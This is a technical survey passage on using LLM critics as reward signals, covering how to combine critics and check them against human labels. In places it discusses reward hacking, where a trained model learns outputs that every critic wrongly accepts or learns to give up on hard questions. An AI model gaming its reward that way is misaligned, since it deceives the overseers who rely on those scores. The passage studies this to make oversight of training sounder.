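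Xin (2026) audited four rule-based checkers in *Where the Verifier Fails* and traced 93% of one checker's wrong rejections to spaces and punctuation. A model can learn to avoid these formatting problems, as in the arithmetic experiments, but wrong rejections caused by a problem's difficulty are harder to avoid. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that critics without an answer key recognise correct answers less often on hard problems. According to figures Gupta and Joshi quote from that study, 49.0% of correct answers were rejected in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. If "I don't know" earned a partial reward, such a critic could teach a model to give up on hard problems it can solve.

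Sampling more answers to the same question doesn't average these errors out. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Xin estimated that one checker's errors on eight answers to a question carried about as much information as 1.7 independent errors, although differences in question difficulty may explain part of this. Yue and Vance found that strict critics' wrong rejections depended more on the question than their wrong acceptances did. That may be why a model can learn a rule about which questions to refuse.

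### Limits of the evidence

Yue and Vance used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answers of a few words and only two to six runs for most settings. In 446 further runs with three smaller models, the critics' rejections still passed to the trained models, but more weakly. Both lost categories came from PopQA. The researchers wrote their list of capitals after noticing in the training data that critics rejected former states. The training included a drift penalty. Without it, 22% to 94% of the answers to new questions changed, so a model trained with a weaker penalty or none might lose the knowledge as well as the willingness to answer.

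The researchers also tried to extend the work to open-ended requests. They collected responses to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories and had two critics score them. The critics' rejections of harmless answers didn't concentrate in any category, so the researchers found no blind spot to test and trained no models. This is mildly reassuring, but a blind spot could still be hidden within a category, as the former-state capitals were in one that critics mostly accepted.

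## Tests of better ways to combine critics

Averaging works well against random variation, such as when a critic gives the same essay a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next. It can be done by running a single critic several times, and it doesn't require labels.

### Repeated scores and clearer criteria

In their test of repeated scoring, which used the benchmark RewardBench 2, Lail and Markham also tried clearer instructions. They added a one-sentence criterion to the prompt, such as whether the mathematical reasoning is valid. With both techniques, their best result was 85.8%, which is 13.5 points above the baseline. But it came from a smaller, cheaper class of model than the baseline did, so the 13.5 points include a change of model. The results for GPT-5.4 alone separate the two techniques:

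| GPT-5.4 | Correct | Tie | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| One score, with criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| Mean of eight scores | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Mean of eight scores, with criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% |

The study counts ties as wrong, and the last column is the remainder. Averaging eight scores removed most of the ties, but some of those ties became wrong choices, so clear mistakes rose from 7.9% to 14.0%. Breaking ties at random would also have raised accuracy, so the 9.8-point gain overstates how much the critic's judgement improved. The gain is still useful in training, because GRPO can't learn which of two responses is better if they have the same score.

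The criterion raised accuracy by 3.0 points with a single score and by 2.1 points with the mean of eight. With a single score, the largest gain was 12 points, in mathematics. A criterion gives the critic information about what the benchmark's designers wanted, which averaging can't supply. Averaging three scores captured most of the gain from averaging eight.

### Estimating error rates from votes

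If some critics are better than others, a weighted vote should beat a simple majority. But the right weights depend on error rates, which a developer without labels doesn't know. The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates them from the votes alone:

1. Treat the majority vote on each item as the provisional answer.
2. Count how often each critic departs from the provisional answers, separately for good and bad responses.
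3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to critics that seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Balasubramanian and colleagues give the weight for a critic that approves a share $\alpha$ of good responses and rejects a share $\beta$ of bad ones:

$$w = \ln\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}$$

A critic that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of response gets a weight of 4.4, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.8. In the earlier example of one strong critic and two weak ones, the strong critic's vote now always decides the panel's verdict, so the panel is right 90% of the time instead of 79%.

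These weights are correct only if the critics err independently. Suppose three of five critics are near-copies. Whenever they agree, they form the majority, so step 2 rates them as almost always right and step 3 gives them even more weight. The other two critics look unreliable because they sometimes contradict the copies. Something like this may explain why, in *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), Dawid–Skene was right only 55% of the time on two sets of preference labels, compared with 70% for a simple majority.

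### Discounting votes that overlap

A small example shows how much near-copies can distort a vote. Five critics, each right 70% of the time, compare responses A and B. The two responses are equally likely to be better. Critics 1, 2 and 3 are near-copies that give a single shared verdict on nine items in ten and vote independently on the rest. All three choose A. Critics 4 and 5, which are independent, choose B.

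If all five critics were independent, each vote would multiply the odds in favor of its choice by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Three votes for A and two for B would give A a 70% chance of being better. But the three near-copies would all choose A 66.4% of the time if A were better and 27.3% of the time if B were better. Their votes together therefore multiply the odds in favor of A by only 2.44, hardly more than one vote would. The two votes for B divide those odds by 5.44. This gives A a 31% chance of being better, so the panel should choose B.

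In practice, the developer has to learn about the overlap from the votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. Like Dawid–Skene, their procedure alternates between guessing the labels and estimating how the critics behave. But for each critic, it also fits an equation that predicts the critic's vote from the other critics' votes. The log-odds that a response is good are then

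$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k$$

where $J_j$ is 1 if critic $j$ approves the response and 0 if it doesn't. The terms $b_{jk}$ let two approvals together count for more or less than they would separately. If critics are as closely linked on good responses as on bad ones, these terms drop out, which leaves a weighted vote whose weights already allow for the overlap. In practice the links can differ a lot. On news summaries, the ten critics voted almost independently on bad summaries but tended to vote together on good ones.

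The researchers fitted the models without labels and compared their accuracy with that of ordinary votes:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

These are large gains, and the simpler version without the $b_{jk}$ terms was within 1.3 points of the full model on every task. However, the researchers tuned the models' settings by hand for the best performance, which may have leaked information from the labels. They also didn't compare the panel with its best single critic. The majority's 56.1% on summaries is suspiciously low, since about half the summaries were correct and the panel included Claude Opus 4.5. The critics may have leaned heavily toward one verdict, for example by approving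 nearly everything. Weights that assume independence corrected most of that, so the Ising model accounts for only the last 6.4 points of the gain.

The researchers' own three-critic example is more extreme than the one above. For one combination of votes, a method that assumes independence gives a response a 96.8% chance of being good when the true chance is 3.8%. But that combination occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all eight possible combinations, assuming independence lowers accuracy from 86% to 84%.

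### Separating quality from shared habits

The Ising model describes links between pairs of critics. Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, also looks for hidden causes that affect many critics at once, such as a liking for long answers. For numerical scores, it works as follows:

1. Calculate which pairs of critics still give high or low scores together after allowing for all the others.
2. Split that pattern into links between particular critics and a few hidden factors that influence many of them.
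3. Decide which hidden factor is quality.
4. Estimate the quality of each response from that factor alone.

Step 3 is the weak point, because a shared bias and real quality can produce the same pattern in the scores. CARE normally assumes that the strongest shared factor is quality. When that assumption seems doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples that people have rated.

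The tests of CARE used panels of 11 to 20 small models. On six datasets with numerical ratings, CARE had a lower error than every alternative tested. The largest reported reduction, 26.8%, was relative to a majority vote on one dataset. The plain mean did better than the majority vote on that dataset, and CARE's error was 9% lower than the mean's. Across all six datasets, CARE reduced error by an average of about 15% relative to the plain mean.

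CARE's other version, for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences, beat the plain mean on all six such datasets by 1 to 13 points. The numerical version did better still on two of the six, but on another it was right only 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for a simple majority vote. A developer without labels would have trouble knowing which version to trust.

Zhao and colleagues also tested shared biases directly, using responses to which GPT-4 had added either emojis and formatting or a fake citation, without changing the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 10, the emojis and formatting changed the panel's mean score by 0.51 points on average, and the fake citations changed it by 0.33. With CARE, the changes were 0.38 and 0.23, a reduction of between a quarter and a third.

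CARE assumes that the strongest factor the critics share is quality, which is a riskier assumption in training. All the responses in a GRPO group come from the same model, so they may differ little in quality but a lot in length or layout. The strongest shared factor could then be a preference for long answers, which CARE would mistake for quality.

### Tests that found little gain

Better weights did much less in Kohli's test, which used the nine critics described earlier. The table shows the accuracy of each method:

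| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights from error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single critic | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On AlphaNLI, Dawid–Skene closed 10.5% of the gap between the real panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent critics would have. Neither Dawid–Skene nor the accuracy weights closed more than that on any dataset, even though the accuracy weights used correct answers from other items. Weights based on error correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

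Kohli concludes that no weighting can get a third independent vote from a panel that contains only about two, and expects CARE to face the same limit. But Kohli didn't run CARE or an Ising model, so the more positive results could still be right. Differences between the panels may explain much of the disagreement. Kohli's critics were about equally accurate, with error rates from 28% to 36% on MNLI, which left little to gain from favouring the better ones. The models in Zhao and colleagues' panels ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and probably differed much more in ability. Running all the methods on the same votes would help show whether the methods or the panels explain the results.

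Afrin and Shihab included CARE among the rules they compared in a test closer to how a panel selects responses. A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school math problems, and each rule chose the solution it scored highest. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for 44 of the problems.

| Rule for five critics | Problems with a correct solution chosen |
|---|---|
| Minimum score | 13 |
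| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights from error correlations | 13 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Best single critic, chosen on other problems | 9 |

The rules differ by too few problems to show that any of them beats the plain mean. The test was also hard for the critics, because only 3% of the model's solutions were correct.

Using more critics helped slightly. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 panels that can be formed from the five critics, so their comparison doesn't depend on which critics were in the smaller panels. The plain mean of all five selected a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single critics did on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the quality of its choice by 0.107 less than they did, on the study's calibrated scale. Even the best single critic overstated quality by 0.104 more than the plain mean.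 A panel can therefore reduce how much the reward overstates quality even when it barely improves the choice of response.

### Cautious rules and diverse panels

The experiments with reward-model ensembles showed that minimum scores and disagreement penalties can catch responses that only some critics overrate, but not errors common to the whole panel. A median guards against malfunctioning critics, but only while most of the panel is sound. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that a single corrupted critic can bias a plain mean without limit, and lists safety refusals and sycophancy among the possible faults. Scoring from 1 to 10 limits the bias, but it can still be serious. If two critics give an answer a 7 and a third gives it a 1 because the subject is sensitive, the mean is 5 and the median is 7.

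Developers can also choose critics whose errors overlap less. In Kohli's data, the most independent set of five critics had an effective number of 2.17, compared with 2.18 for all nine, so dropping the other four would save nearly half the cost of running the panel with little loss of independence. But finding that set requires labels for the correct answers. Without them, a developer can see only which critics disagree, and a critic may disagree with the others because it is weak.

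Independence and accuracy can also conflict. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel made the remaining eight critics slightly less independent but raised the majority's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6). This was the largest gain from removing any of the nine critics, so part of it may be luck.

### Critics that discuss before deciding

In a discussion, unlike in a vote, a critic that notices a flaw can point it out to the others. But a persuasive mistake can spread the same way, and Zhou and colleagues' bias tests showed that critics often give in to a supposed majority.

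*CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a discussion among four critics: Mistral Large, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Each critic first gives a verdict, a confidence score and its reasons. If the critics disagree, they read one another's reasons and revise their verdicts, for up to three rounds. If they still disagree, a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decides.

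The panel scored news summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted how often it gave exactly the same score as human experts:

| Quality | After discussion | Best single critic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49.5% | 47.7% |
| Coherence | 40.4% | 38.9% |
| Fluency | 46.9% | 46.8% |
| Consistency with the article | 48.2% | 55.9% |

The gains on the first three qualities are small, and the stronger model that settled disagreements may have produced some of them. The study compared the discussion with single critics and another form of discussion, but not with a simple vote on the first verdicts, so it can't show how much the discussion itself added.

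The result for consistency suggests that discussion can preserve a shared bias. When Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku were wrong about consistency, their scores were too low 90% and 95% of the time, respectively. Mistral Large was the most accurate model, and its wrong scores were too low 76% of the time. After discussion, the panel's wrong scores were too low 90% of the time, about as often as those of the two Claude models. The panel was also less accurate than Mistral Large alone.

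*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes some of the same researchers, trained a single 14-billion-parameter model to write out a whole panel discussion. The team ran a real panel on 20,000 human-labeled pairs of responses and kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human label. If the team discarded the rest only for being wrong, the panel agreed with the human labels, which allowed ties, less than half the time.

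One discussion is about how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take four hours. Both responses say 16 hours. Only one critic notices at first that the shirts dry at the same time, so the answer is still four hours. The final judge adopts this point and declares a tie. The discussion corrected the panel's reasoning, but two of the three critics had already voted for a tie, one of them because it thought both responses were equally good. A majority vote would therefore have given the same verdict.

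The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning. One part of the reward gave its heaviest penalty when the discussion turned a correct initial majority into a wrong verdict. The finished model chose correctly on 74.5% of the difficult pairs in JudgeBench, compared with 67.1% for the best of the larger models they tested. This shows that a small critic can learn a great deal from such discussions when human labels filter out the bad ones, but not that an unfiltered discussion is more accurate than a vote.

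Discussion probably helps most when critics can check one another's claims. Salimi and colleagues' critics could do this by consulting a published abstract. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes critics that run code or search for evidence before deciding. It says collaboration reduces the bias of single critics, but its comparison of five such systems found uneven gains on preference benchmarks.

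### What each method can fix without labels

None of these studies trained a model on rewards from Dawid–Skene, CARE or an Ising model, so the results in the table apply only to judging a fixed set of responses.

| Error | Method that can reduce it | What the method depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation in one critic's scores | Repeated scoring | Errors that change from run to run |
| A mistake that only one critic makes | Mean or median | Other critics that judge the response correctly |
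| A critic that is often wrong | Dawid–Skene | Critics that err independently |
| Mistakes common to a group of similar critics | Ising model or CARE | Enough good critics outside the group |
| A flaw that only one critic notices | Discussion | Other critics that can check the claim |
| A bias that most critics share | CARE, in part | Quality having a stronger effect on scores than the bias |

If every critic has the same bias and it affects scores as strongly as quality does, none of these methods is reliable, because no one can tell the bias from quality using the scores alone. A developer who already suspects a particular bias can still write a criterion against it, such as an instruction to ignore length, but needs an anchor to find out whether the criterion worked.

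## Statistical methods for checking critics against human labels

For open-ended tasks, developers usually check critics against a set of human labels. About a hundred labelled items can show whether a critic agrees with people as well as they agree with one another, but guaranteeing a useful limit on an error that a whole panel shares can take a thousand times as many. Most of the methods work the same way for a panel's combined verdict as for a single critic's.

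### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that the critic and a person label the same way. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. The table shows two invented critics, each tested on 100 answers.

| Human label | Critic 1 accepts | Critic 1 rejects | Critic 2 accepts | Critic 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 45 | 5 | 88 | 2 |
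| Bad | 5 | 45 | 8 | 2 |

Both critics agree with the human labels on 90 of the 100 answers, but critic 2 accepts eight of the ten bad ones. Its agreement is high only because most of the answers are good, and a critic that accepted every answer would also reach 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

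For critic 1, chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.9 - 0.5)/0.5, or 0.80. For critic 2, 90% of the human labels are "good" and the critic accepts 96% of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.868, and kappa is only 0.24.

Kappa also depends on the proportion of good answers in the sample. If critic 1 kept the same error rates but judged 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, its kappa would fall from 0.80 to 0.59. Reporting how often the critic rejects good answers and how often it accepts bad ones is therefore safer.

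A critic that often agrees with human labels can still rank models incorrectly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a critic with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points. In the worst case, it could rank two models in the wrong order even if their true scores differ by almost 30 points.

Such reversals are most likely when the models are better than the critic. Suppose a critic answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Two models also get those 80 right, plus 5 and 15 of the others, for totals of 85 and 95. If the critic's answers serve as the key, the weaker model scores 95 and the stronger one 85, because every extra correct answer contradicts the critic. Training that makes a model more accurate than its critic can therefore lower the model's measured score.

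GRPO uses only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so a critic's agreement with human labels should also be measured within each prompt. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit by Landesberg of 5,000 prompts with four responses each, in which a critic's overall correlation with the labels badly overstated how well it chose among responses to the same prompt. A critic can achieve a high overall correlation just by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers.

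### Could the critic replace an annotator?

People disagree with one another, so no critic can match all of them, and it is hard to say what level of agreement is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the human annotators themselves as the standard. Their test works as follows:

1. At least three people and the critic label the same 50 to 100 items.
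2. Set one person aside. On each item, check whether the critic or that person agrees better with the remaining people.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the critic does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the critic. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the critic's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the critic is.
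5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The critic passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The recommended allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose that on 100 items the critic does better than an expert on 12, the expert does better on 18 and they tie on 70. The critic does at least as well as the expert on a 0.82 share of the items, and the expert does at least as well as the critic on a 0.88 share. The critic wins with the expert allowance, because the gap of 0.06 is reliably smaller than 0.2. It would not win with an allowance of 0.1, because 100 items are too few to rule out a true gap that large.

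The test is therefore easiest to pass where human labels are most expensive. That is reasonable for a researcher who needs many labels and can tolerate some extra noise, but less so for a reward, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the critic's additional mistakes.

The test needs the same people to label many of the same items, which is impractical when hundreds of crowdworkers label a few each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the critic's label and measures how much agreement among the three changes. It repeats this on 300 random resamples of the items. The critic passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, agreement falls by less than a tenth of the gap between human agreement and perfect agreement. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, agreement with the critic included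 must stay above 0.56.

In simulations with 100 items, 88% of the critics that were more accurate than the simulated people passed this test, and fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones did. On a set of photographs with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across 20 datasets, critics passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each.

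The test result means little when human labellers barely agree with each other. A critic giving random labels began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is 0.2 or above. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below 0.2. Developers who train on preferences may need to improve their labelling instructions before they can test a critic.

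Both tests also treat whatever most people prefer as correct. If annotators favor a confident tone, a critic that also favors it is more likely to pass. Passing only supports replacing one of several annotators with the critic. The other annotators can outvote one person's odd preference, but a model trained on a single critic's verdicts will learn to satisfy that critic's odd preferences.

### The true share of good answers

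A developer often wants to know how many of a model's answers are good, and the critic's pass rate is a biased estimate of that. The equation that Jain and colleagues used to correct for leniency comes from medical testing, where the share of positive tests differs from the share of people who are ill. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval to it. If a critic accepts a share $q_1$ of good answers, rejects a share $q_0$ of bad ones and passes a share $\hat p$ overall, the estimated share of good answers is

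$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a critic accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and passes 60% of a model's answers. The estimated share of good answers is (0.6 - 0.3)/(0.9 - 0.3), or 50%. If 500 of 1,000 answers are good, the critic accepts 450 good answers and 150 bad ones, which matches the 60% pass rate.

This critic overstates the share of good answers when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is above 75%. It also makes progress look smaller than it is. If the true share rises from 50% to 80%, the pass rate rises only from 60% to 78%.

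In practice, the two error rates come from a limited number of human labels, so they are uncertain too. The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers that only the critic judged, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good answers that people labelled. With 1,000 answers and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval is roughly 50% plus or minus 10 points. An interval that ignored the critic's errors would be 60% plus or minus 3 points, which is much narrower and misses the true value. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels, so having the critic judge a million more answers would only reduce the 10 points to 9.

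Two hundred human labels on randomly chosen answers would alone give an interval of plus or minus 7 points. The correction improves on human labels alone only if the critic is accurate enough. If half the model's answers are good, and the critic recognises good and bad answers equally well, the critic must be right more than about 85% of the time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven critics on human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. None met their condition for improving on human labels, although stronger critics came closer. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

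The correction lets developers reuse the labels when the share of good answers changes, as long as the critic's error rates stay the same. Reward hacking changes those rates. Suppose half of the model's answers are still good, but the critic now accepts 60% of the bad ones instead of 30%. The pass rate rises to 75%. Correcting it with the old error rates also gives an estimate of 75% good answers, so the developer sees a 25-point gain even though the share of good answers has not changed.

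Correcting separately for different kinds of answer can prevent some of these mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates for each group, such as short and long answers, correcting each group's result and averaging them. For example, a critic might accept 85% of good and 10% of bad short answers, but 95% of good and 50% of bad long ones. If half the answers are long, its average rates are 90% and 30%, as before. If training then makes every answer long while half are still good, the pass rate is 72.5%. Correcting this with the average rates gives an estimate that 71% of answers are good, while using the rates for long answers gives the correct 50%.

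*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using a single set of critic error rates by default when comparing two models, and recommends reporting the critic's error rates with confidence intervals. The comparison isn't reliable if the critic separates good answers from bad ones much better for one model than for the other. When the models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

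### When a person should decide

Instead of correcting an average, a developer can let the critic decide the easy cases and send the others to people. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) choose the dividing line so that it comes with a guarantee. A developer first decides how often the critic may disagree with people, for example 10% of the time, and then takes these steps:

1. People label a few hundred comparisons. The main experiment used 500.
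2. The critic judges the same comparisons and gives each verdict a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Start with a threshold close to 1. Among the comparisons above it, count how often the critic disagrees with the human majority, and calculate the highest true rate of disagreement that is still plausible.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before that plausible rate exceeds 10%.

Suppose 200 comparisons are above a threshold and the critic gets 12 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 6%, and the upper limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval is about 9%. This limit is below the developer's target, so the threshold is acceptable. At a lower threshold, the critic gets 27 of 300 wrong. The observed rate of 9% is below the target, but the upper limit of 11.5% is above it, so the developer keeps the stricter threshold.

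The guarantee is then that, with at least 90% probability, the critic will agree with the human majority on at least 90% of new comparisons above the threshold. This holds only if the new comparisons come from the same source as the labelled ones.

Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a cheap critic first and passing uncertain cases to two stronger ones. The system decided 55.7% of the comparisons and met the 90% target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 never met the target when it decided every case. With a threshold based on the observed rate instead of the upper limit, GPT-4 met the target only 47.5% of the time.

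Critics tend to be overconfident. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 chose the response that people preferred 72% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues reduced this gap to 9.5 points by prompting the critic five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the results.

Overconfidence alone doesn't break the guarantee, because the threshold depends on how often the critic was actually wrong, but it does reduce the number of cases the critic can decide. In a panel, the natural measure of confidence is the share of critics that agree, so an error they all share gets the highest possible confidence. In Kohli's data, 9.1% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong. No threshold is stricter than unanimity, so a developer who wanted 95% agreement with human labels on those items would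 have to send all of them to people.

Training can break the guarantee, because the model's new responses no longer come from the same source as the labelled ones. If the model learns to write bad answers that every critic confidently accepts, those answers pass the threshold and no person sees them. The target also allows a 10% error rate, and those errors could all favour longer answers.

In the Reddit experiment, 44% of cases fell below the threshold, far too many for people to judge during a training run. Dropping them is easier but can add bias. Dorner and colleagues point out that if the critic abstains more often where the model does well, or more often where it does badly, the remaining cases misrepresent the model's performance.

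### How many labels critics can save

The correction for the share of good answers uses human labels only to measure the critic's errors. It is better to use the same labels to estimate the share directly, and to use the critic's verdicts to refine that estimate. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Dorner and colleagues analyse, takes the critic's average score on a large set of answers and adds the average difference between human and critic scores on a smaller labelled set. If a critic passes 60% of 100,000 answers, and on 200 labelled answers it passes 61% while people pass 50%, the estimate is 60 - 11, or 49%. An improved version adjusts the critic's weight so that, in theory, an unhelpful critic can't make the estimate worse.

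With unlimited critic verdicts, the method makes each human label worth as much as

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the critic's verdicts and the human labels. For the critic that accepts 90% of good and 30% of bad answers, with half the answers good, $\rho^2$ is 0.375 and the factor is 1.6. Two hundred labels then do the work of 320, and the interval narrows from 7 points either side to about 5.5.

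Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with the same kind of data. They also prove that if the critic's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, a developer still needs at least half as many human labels as without a critic. This is because a critic can be accurate without being useful when most answers are good. For example, a critic that accepts every answer is then usually right, but its verdicts save no labels.

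The savings in their experiments were usually smaller than this limit. On multiple-choice questions and chat comparisons, the factor stayed below 2 except when strong critics judged a much weaker model. Using the critic's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

A critic can save more human labels if judging is easier than doing the task. For example, checking whether a summary contains a particular fact could be easier than writing the summary. If the critic makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4. A panel can also exceed a factor of 2 if its combined verdict is right more often than the model, but shared errors make that harder. The limit applies to measuring a model's average score, not to the number of labels a developer needs to train a good critic or model.

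### Measuring an error the critics share

A developer estimates the critics' common error by subtracting the human label from each critic's score. If the label is wrong, every critic appears to make the same mistake. Suppose a response has a true quality of 6, and three critics all score it 6, but the annotator scores it 5. All three critics then appear to overrate it by a point.

Annotator error can make a panel's effective number of critics look much smaller than it is. If nine critics have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the annotator's errors have a variance of 0.5, the critics' measured errors have a correlation of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The panel then appears to have an effective number of 2.5 instead of 9. Averaging the labels of five such annotators, with independent errors, reduces the error variance of the human label to 0.1 and raises the apparent number to 5.2. Kohli's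 estimate of about two effective critics is less vulnerable because each item had labels from 100 people.

A second anchor can remove the distortion without so many labels. Let $\bar e$ be the panel's true error on a response, and let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the errors of the two anchors. The panel's measured errors are $\bar e - \eta_1$ and $\bar e - \eta_2$, and their product is

$$(\bar e-\eta_1)(\bar e-\eta_2) = \bar e^2 - \bar e\,\eta_1 - \bar e\,\eta_2 + \eta_1\eta_2$$

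If all the errors are independent and average zero, the last three terms average to zero over many responses, leaving the variance of the panel's error. For the earlier panel of nine critics with a correlation of 0.4, that variance is 0.47. Using one annotator whose error variance is 0.5 would give an estimate of 0.97, while using two would give the correct value.

Independent anchors are hard to find. If both anchors make the same random mistakes, the distortion returns. If both share the critics' preference for long answers, the measured errors no longer include that preference, and the panel looks better than it is. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate critic. Using two language models as anchors may not be enough. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, the scores had a rank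 correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but -0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab also published a certificate, a guaranteed limit on how much a panel overstates the response it picks. It compares two responses to the same prompt, which removes any error that affects both equally. It then estimates the variance of the panel's error from $m$ such pairs and adds a safety margin in case the sample was lucky. With all scores between 0 and 1 and a 2.5% risk of error, the margin is

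$$4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.025)}{2m}}$$

They tested the method on mathematics problems, using the answer key as one anchor and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs, the margin was 0.61, while the typical estimate of the variance was 0.017. The resulting limit on the panel's error was as large as the scoring scale allowed, so it ruled nothing out. The same was true of all 855 combinations of panel, combining rule and number of responses.

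The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. Reducing it to about 0.017 would take roughly 100,000. The certificate needs so many because it assumes almost nothing about the errors except their range, so it must allow for rare, very large errors that 80 pairs could easily miss.

### A sampling plan for a training run

A check during training should use fresh outputs from the current model, because error rates and thresholds can go out of date as the model changes. Afrin and Shihab note that a critic's accuracy on a standard benchmark can't replace this check, because the benchmark doesn't contain the responses that training has produced.

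One workable plan uses 300 prompts that the model doesn't train on, 50 of each of six kinds. For each prompt, the developer collects two random responses from the current model, plus the response that the panel ranks first in a group of the usual training size. Three people label each response as good or bad and say which they prefer, without seeing the critics' verdicts. Each check therefore uses 900 responses and 2,700 good-or-bad labels.

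Human labels on the random responses show the critics' error rates, and several labels per item show whether people agree enough for those rates to be meaningful. The panel's first choices need a separate analysis because the panel is more likely to have overrated them. If people prefer the first choice to a random response on 60% of the 300 prompts, the 95% interval is about 54% to 66%, so the panel is still picking better responses. If the figure falls to around 50%, the reward no longer selects for what people want.

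The developer should report results separately for each kind of prompt. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can become biased when a critic is more accurate on some parts of a test set than on others. Calderon and colleagues found such differences within a single task involving images of skin lesions. Every model passed their test on colour, but the models did poorly on shape.

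This plan uses 100 random responses for each kind. If half of them are bad and a critic accepts 30% of those, the 95% interval extends about 13 percentage points either side. A sample of this size can reveal a serious weakness but not a modest one, nor a problem confined to a small part of a category, such as the capitals of former states. Applying Yue and Vance's count of rejections to narrower topics can show where to look.

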